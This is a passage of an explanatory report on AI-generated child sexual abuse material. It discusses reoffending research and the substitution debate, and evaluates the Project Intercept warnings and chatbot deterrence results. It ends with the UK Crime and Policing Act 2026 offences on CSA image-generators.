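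The risk of a new contact offence is much higher for people who have already committed one. *Temporal Order of Sexual Offending Is Risk-Relevant* cites a study of 4,658 men with CSAM offences. After five years, 0.3% of those with only image offences had committed a new contact offence, compared with 6% of those who also had contact offences. In a UK study with an average follow-up of 13 years, the figures were 3% and 9%. Baskurt, O’Donaghy and Babchishin (2026), in *Understanding Variations Among Individuals With Child Sexual Exploitation Material Offences*, found that men with both kinds of offence also had more prior offences and identified more strongly with children emotionally.

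Official records miss many offences. *Prioritizing Indecent Image Offenders* cites an earlier meta-analysis in which 12% of online offenders had a past contact offence in official records, but 55% reported one themselves. If records missed later offences at the same rate, the 0.66% would become about 3%, which still leaves most image offenders without a later contact offence. This is only an illustration, because the self-reports and the official records came from different groups of people.

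These rates apply to convicted people, and most viewers never reach court. Denis wrote that in 2015 police were arresting about 4,500 people a year while an estimated 100,000 were offending. Undetected viewers could be less dangerous than convicted ones, if police concentrate on the people who seem most likely to abuse a child, or more dangerous, because nobody is supervising them or restricting their contact with children.

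The low rates don't disprove the gateway claim, either. To test it, researchers would need to compare people who view AI images with similar people who don't. Viewing could triple a person's risk and still leave it under 1%, and across a very large number of viewers even a small increase would mean many more abused children. The rates do rule out the idea that viewing images usually leads to contact abuse within a few years, at least for convicted people and recorded offences.

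### Could synthetic images replace real ones?

Some writers have suggested the opposite, that synthetic images could reduce abuse. Ó Ciardha and colleagues trace the argument to philosophers, especially Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Sterri, who wrote about computer-generated material in 2018. The argument is that if no real child is involved, making and viewing an image may not be harmful in itself, and that having this outlet might keep some people from abusing a child.

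The argument for substitution is strongest for someone who would otherwise view recordings of real abuse. If a wholly synthetic image replaced a recording, one fewer person would see the victim's abuse, and there might be less demand for new abuse. Some population studies also suggest that substitution happens. Research on the Czech Republic, for example, associated wider access to pornography, including CSAM, with lower rates of sexual offending. But many other things can change in a country at the same time, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues consider such natural experiments hard to interpret.

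They first dispute the argument's premise. Many AI images do involve real children, because people use AI to alter photographs of them, and at least one widely used training dataset contained links to CSAM. This is a strong reply to the claim that AI-generated CSAM in general is harmless, but it has less force against the hypothetical case the philosophers had in mind, an image made without abuse material or any real child's likeness.

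They also object that people view AI images alone and in unlimited quantities, whereas a doctor can give a drug user a measured dose under supervision. Users can tailor the images to their own fantasies and make them more extreme, and online communities may reassure users that nobody is being harmed. Ó Ciardha and colleagues conclude that these risks substantially outweigh any "speculative benefit". The differences from supervised treatment are real, but the claim that they lead to escalation, like the gateway claim, rests largely on theory and on research into older material.

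The helpline's figures are only weak evidence against the idea that AI images substitute for real ones. Of the callers who had used AI images, 91% had also seen real ones, which is more than one would expect if AI images reliably kept people away from real ones. But some of those callers may have switched from real images to AI ones, and people for whom the switch worked would have less reason to call.

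Ó Ciardha and colleagues leave open the possibility that carefully controlled synthetic material, distinct from AI-generated CSAM and made without depicting or drawing on real children, might help some individuals avoid offending. They say any research on this would have to stay within the law and meet strict ethical and evidential standards. They do not settle whether any benefit would be sexual or would come from meeting a need for relationships.

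## Warning messages, including on AI services, and the changes the charity asks for

The charity mainly responds to online offending by reaching people at the moment they look for CSAM, whether or not AI produced it. Through Project Intercept, technology companies show these people a warning that points them to Stop It Now. The charity estimates that the warnings appeared at least 70 million times in 2024 and 2025, and that about one in a hundred led to someone visiting its self-help pages. It has published no separate results for AI services.

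### How a warning works

The company first decides what will trigger a warning. Search engines and pornography sites usually use a list of keywords. Mega, an encrypted cloud storage service, uses links to files. Mega cannot see what its users store, so it relies on the public to report links to CSAM. It then disables the account behind the link, and anyone who later tries to open the link sees a warning.

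The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Project Intercept* lists four points that every warning should include: viewing sexual images of children is a crime, it harms children, it has consequences for the offender, and help is available. The charity chose these points after research with arrested offenders. Clicking the offer of help opens the first page of Get Help, where people can read the modules or contact an adviser.

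*Trigger for change* (Smith, Frost and Fisher, 2026), the charity's report on the project, describes "Simon", a 25-year-old in Peru who regularly viewed CSAM. He saw the warning when he tried to open files on Mega. He read the Stop It Now website in Spanish, then used a translation tool to chat with an adviser in the UK, who suggested some first steps and encouraged him to keep in touch.

A warning can miss people looking for CSAM if its trigger is too narrow, or reach people who are not looking for it if the trigger is too broad. "Alex", a married father of two, called the helpline twice in 2022 after seeing a warning on a pornography site. He said he had looked only for legal adult material, and the adviser explained that search terms implying a lack of consent could also trigger the warning.

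### Warnings on AI services

Nominet's *More than 70 million attempts to access child sexual abuse imagery intercepted* lists the AI companies OpenAI, Stability AI and Civitai among those that have deployed warnings. Nominet, which runs the UK's internet domain registry, funds the project. Carroll (2026), in *More than 70 million warnings sent to people*, lists OpenAI's ChatGPT among the services that show a warning when someone looks for CSAM, and says the warning makes the same four points.

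The companies and the charity have published little beyond this. Smith and colleagues reproduce warnings from Mega, Google, TikTok, Facebook and Pornhub, but none from an AI company. They do not say how often AI services show a warning, how many users click on it, or whether users then stop asking for illegal images. They add that technology companies are often reluctant to publish such data.

The charity plans to run experiments with two partner companies, covering pornography and AI services, before the project ends in June 2027. These may provide better evidence. Each company will randomly assign users different versions of a warning and compare what they do next. This will show which wording works better. To learn whether a warning works better than none, the companies would also need to show some users no warning, which they may be unwilling to do.

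Warnings can reach only people who use services whose operators agree to show them. Operators of tools built to produce CSAM have no reason to agree, so warnings will miss some of the most committed users.

### The results for 2024 and 2025

The charity approached 50 companies over the two years and ended up with 22 active warnings. It estimated the total of 70 million from information those companies provided. The count of click-throughs is more reliable because most of the warnings contain tracking links: 682,730 people in 131 countries, or about 28,000 a month.

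The Lucy Faithfull Foundation headlined its announcement "We've intercepted 70 million people", but that is the number of warnings, not people. One person can trigger dozens, and the charity does not know how many people saw them. If each person saw seven on average, for example, the warnings reached 10 million people and about 7% of them clicked through. Alex's case also suggests that not every warning stopped an attempt to find CSAM.

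Sonia Livingstone, a professor who studies children's lives online, told UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, that the number of click-throughs "seems low" and was disappointing. The charity replies that a warning mainly works by making people stop, and that some who distrust the link may find Stop It Now on their own later. Both are plausible, but neither can be confirmed from the 70 million figure, which doesn't cover what people did after the warning.

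The charity also reports an "engagement rate" of 81%, the share of visits that lasted more than ten seconds and included at least one page view. Every visit includes a page view, so someone who looks at the opening page for eleven seconds can count as engaged. Visitors viewed just over two million pages in total, or about three each. Some no doubt worked through the modules, but these figures do not show how many, or whether anyone stopped viewing CSAM.

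Click-throughs also depend heavily on the warning's design. During the pandemic, Google accidentally removed the link to Stop It Now from its UK warning, and visits fell from about 200 a week to none until Google restored it. In February 2025 Google moved the offer of help to the top of the warning, and visits rose in both the UK and Ireland. After several changes to Bing's warning, the UK click-through rate rose by 47%. On Mega, which runs the project's most prolific warning, the rate has fallen since the launch in May 2024, perhaps because users have grown used to the message.

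These changes affect Stop It Now's statistics. Warnings send about 340,000 people a year to the website, and Get Help has a little over 400,000 users a year worldwide. If the two figures are comparable, most Get Help users arrive through a warning, and if one large company redesigned its warnings, that could noticeably change how many people the charity reports reaching.

### The chatbot trial

The best evidence that warnings deter people comes from an earlier trial on Pornhub's UK site. From February 2021, the site showed a written warning to anyone whose search matched a list of banned terms. In March 2022, the IWF and the charity added a chatbot, which used prepared replies to tell users about Stop It Now. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the University of Tasmania, evaluated the next 18 months and reports the following results.

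| What the researchers counted | Number | Per million displays |
|---|---|---|
| Displays of the warning and chatbot | about 2.8 million | |
| Requests to the chatbot for details of help | 1,656 | about 590 |
| Visits to Stop It Now from the chatbot | 490 | 175 |
| Contacts with the helpline | 68 | 24 |

The 68 contacts came from 46 people, although *Chatbots and warning messages* (Smith, 2024), the charity's own account of the trial, describes them as 68 callers. A few of the 46 mentioned other websites, so some may have seen a warning elsewhere. Some called because they wanted help to change, others because they were terrified that the police were coming, and some because they wanted the adviser to remove the warning so they could carry on browsing.

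The share of searches that triggered a warning fell significantly over the trial. It was 0.101% in July 2021, when there was only the written warning, and 0.080% in July 2022, when there was also the chatbot. In July 2023 the partners switched the chatbot off for four weeks, and the share rose to 0.088%. Smith treats this rise as a sign that the chatbot had been working.

The evidence that the chatbot reduced searches is weaker than it looks. The share was 13% lower in July 2023 than in July 2021, although the chatbot was off in both months, so something else must have reduced searches too. The written warning could have done this, but the researchers had no data from before its introduction. The partners had also reworded that warning twice in the two months before they switched off the chatbot, which makes July 2023 hard to compare with the year before. When the chatbot returned in August,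 the share was not significantly different from its level before the chatbot's launch, but this comparison uses only a few weeks of data.

In 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning, the user triggered only one. The charity also often cites this result, saying that a single warning was enough to stop searches for illegal material in those sessions. But some of those users would have made only one such search anyway, and others may have gone to a different site to look for CSAM. Someone who returns on another device or in a private window also starts a new session, so one person can account for several sessions. Without a comparison group that saw no warning, the researchers could not tell how many people the warning stopped. Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, but still conclude that the warning and chatbot reduced searches.

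Smith describes an experiment by the same university team that included a comparison group. The researchers set up a men's fitness website with advertisements for "barely legal" pornography. People who clicked on an advertisement saw either one of seven warnings or no warning. Far fewer of those who saw a warning tried to continue. This is good evidence that a warning can stop someone in the moment, though the advertisements offered pornography that sounded legal, and people looking for CSAM may be more determined.

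Together, the trial and the experiment make it likely that warnings deter some people, at least briefly, but neither involved an AI service. Someone who asks an AI service for an illegal image may be curious about what it will produce, and could respond to a warning quite differently from someone searching a pornography site.

### Whether the helpline changes behaviour

Warnings have a lasting benefit only if people stop offending afterwards, with or without help. The 2014 NatCen evaluation, carried out years before AI image generators existed, provides some evidence that the helpline helps people stop. According to Stop It Now, participants who had offended said their wellbeing had improved, they were more motivated to stop, and they had addressed beliefs that had allowed them to offend.

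The charity first promised the results of the new external evaluation for spring or summer 2026. In May 2026 Nominet gave the date as "later in 2026", and the charity had not announced the results on its news page by mid-August. The evaluation's three-week follow-up can show whether callers took the steps they agreed with an adviser, but it is too short to show whether they stay away from CSAM.

The charity is also running an anonymous survey of adults who access sexual images of children, which it advertises on the Stop It Now website. According to Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *LFF Deterrence*, the survey covers how people find the images, including through AI, what they think of warnings, and what might block their access. It takes up to 20 minutes and does not record IP addresses. The charity may share the anonymous answers with other charities and the National Crime Agency, which could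 discourage some people from taking part.

The survey could reach people who would never speak to an adviser. If it includes a question about whether they saw AI images or other CSAM first, it could also provide some of the information missing from the helpline's 91% figure. But people who visit a website about stopping are probably more worried about their behaviour than most people who view CSAM. For Project Intercept, researchers at Anglia Ruskin University separately surveyed more than 3,000 users of a dark web CSAM forum, who should include more people with no wish to stop. The results were due later in 2026.

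### What the charity asks for

The Lucy Faithfull Foundation wants every online service where people look for CSAM to show warnings and link to Stop It Now. In 2024 Smith also urged companies to design their products with child safety in mind, share data with researchers and be open about offending on their platforms. The charity's help with warnings is free while Nominet's funding lasts, so a company pays only for its engineers' time.

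The charity wants the regulator, Ofcom, to require warnings on more services. Ofcom's codes of practice currently require them only on large search services. In December 2024 Ofcom accepted one of the charity's suggestions and added that services should develop their warnings with an expert in deterring these offences. It declined to extend the measure to other services for now, but said it would review this as evidence grew. Extending it to AI services would be easier to justify if the companies already showing warnings published their results.

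Other organisations have different priorities. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) called on the EU in October 2026 to act on AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, the IWF also asks for technology that blocks nude images on teenagers' phones. The NSPCC, a UK children's charity, has argued that the law should require AI developers to test whether their models can produce CSAM.

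### New UK law on AI tools

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on 29 April 2026. It creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "CSA image-generator", which is anything made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The definition includes programs, electronic files and online services. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A person has a defence if they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what the tool was, or if they received it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

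The offence applies across the UK, but in Scotland it covers only tools for producing photographs and realistic imitations of them, not drawn images. A government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence is aimed at offenders who adapt a model to make it better at producing CSAM, and will not criminalise AI developers whose models other people misuse. The factsheet cites the IWF's figures in support of the offence but does not mention the helpline's.

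The new offence changes little for most of the helpline's callers, because viewing or making the images was already illegal. It matters to those who keep or share a specialised tool. Previously, they could do so legally if they had no illegal images. The Act also extends the existing ban on manuals for abusing children to cover advice on using AI to create CSAM.

These offences were not in force when the Act passed, and in late August 2026 the official online text still marked them as awaiting a start date. A July guide by the law firm DWF, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, lists "image generators" among the matters already in force, but its brief entry does not identify the offence, so the official text is the better source.

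The Act also provides for a legal defence to cover the testing of AI models. Until now, developers risked committing an offence if they checked whether a model could produce CSAM, as the government explains in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The Act lets the Secretary of State permit particular organisations to run such tests, but it does not give every developer the right to test or impose the duty that the NSPCC wants.

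The government's page on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the Act also criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply "nudifying" apps, which alter a photograph so that the person in it appears naked. Most of the Act takes effect on dates that the Secretary of State sets by regulations. Datalaw's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a training course for lawyers, says that a second group of provisions took effect on 29 June but many offences were not yet in force.
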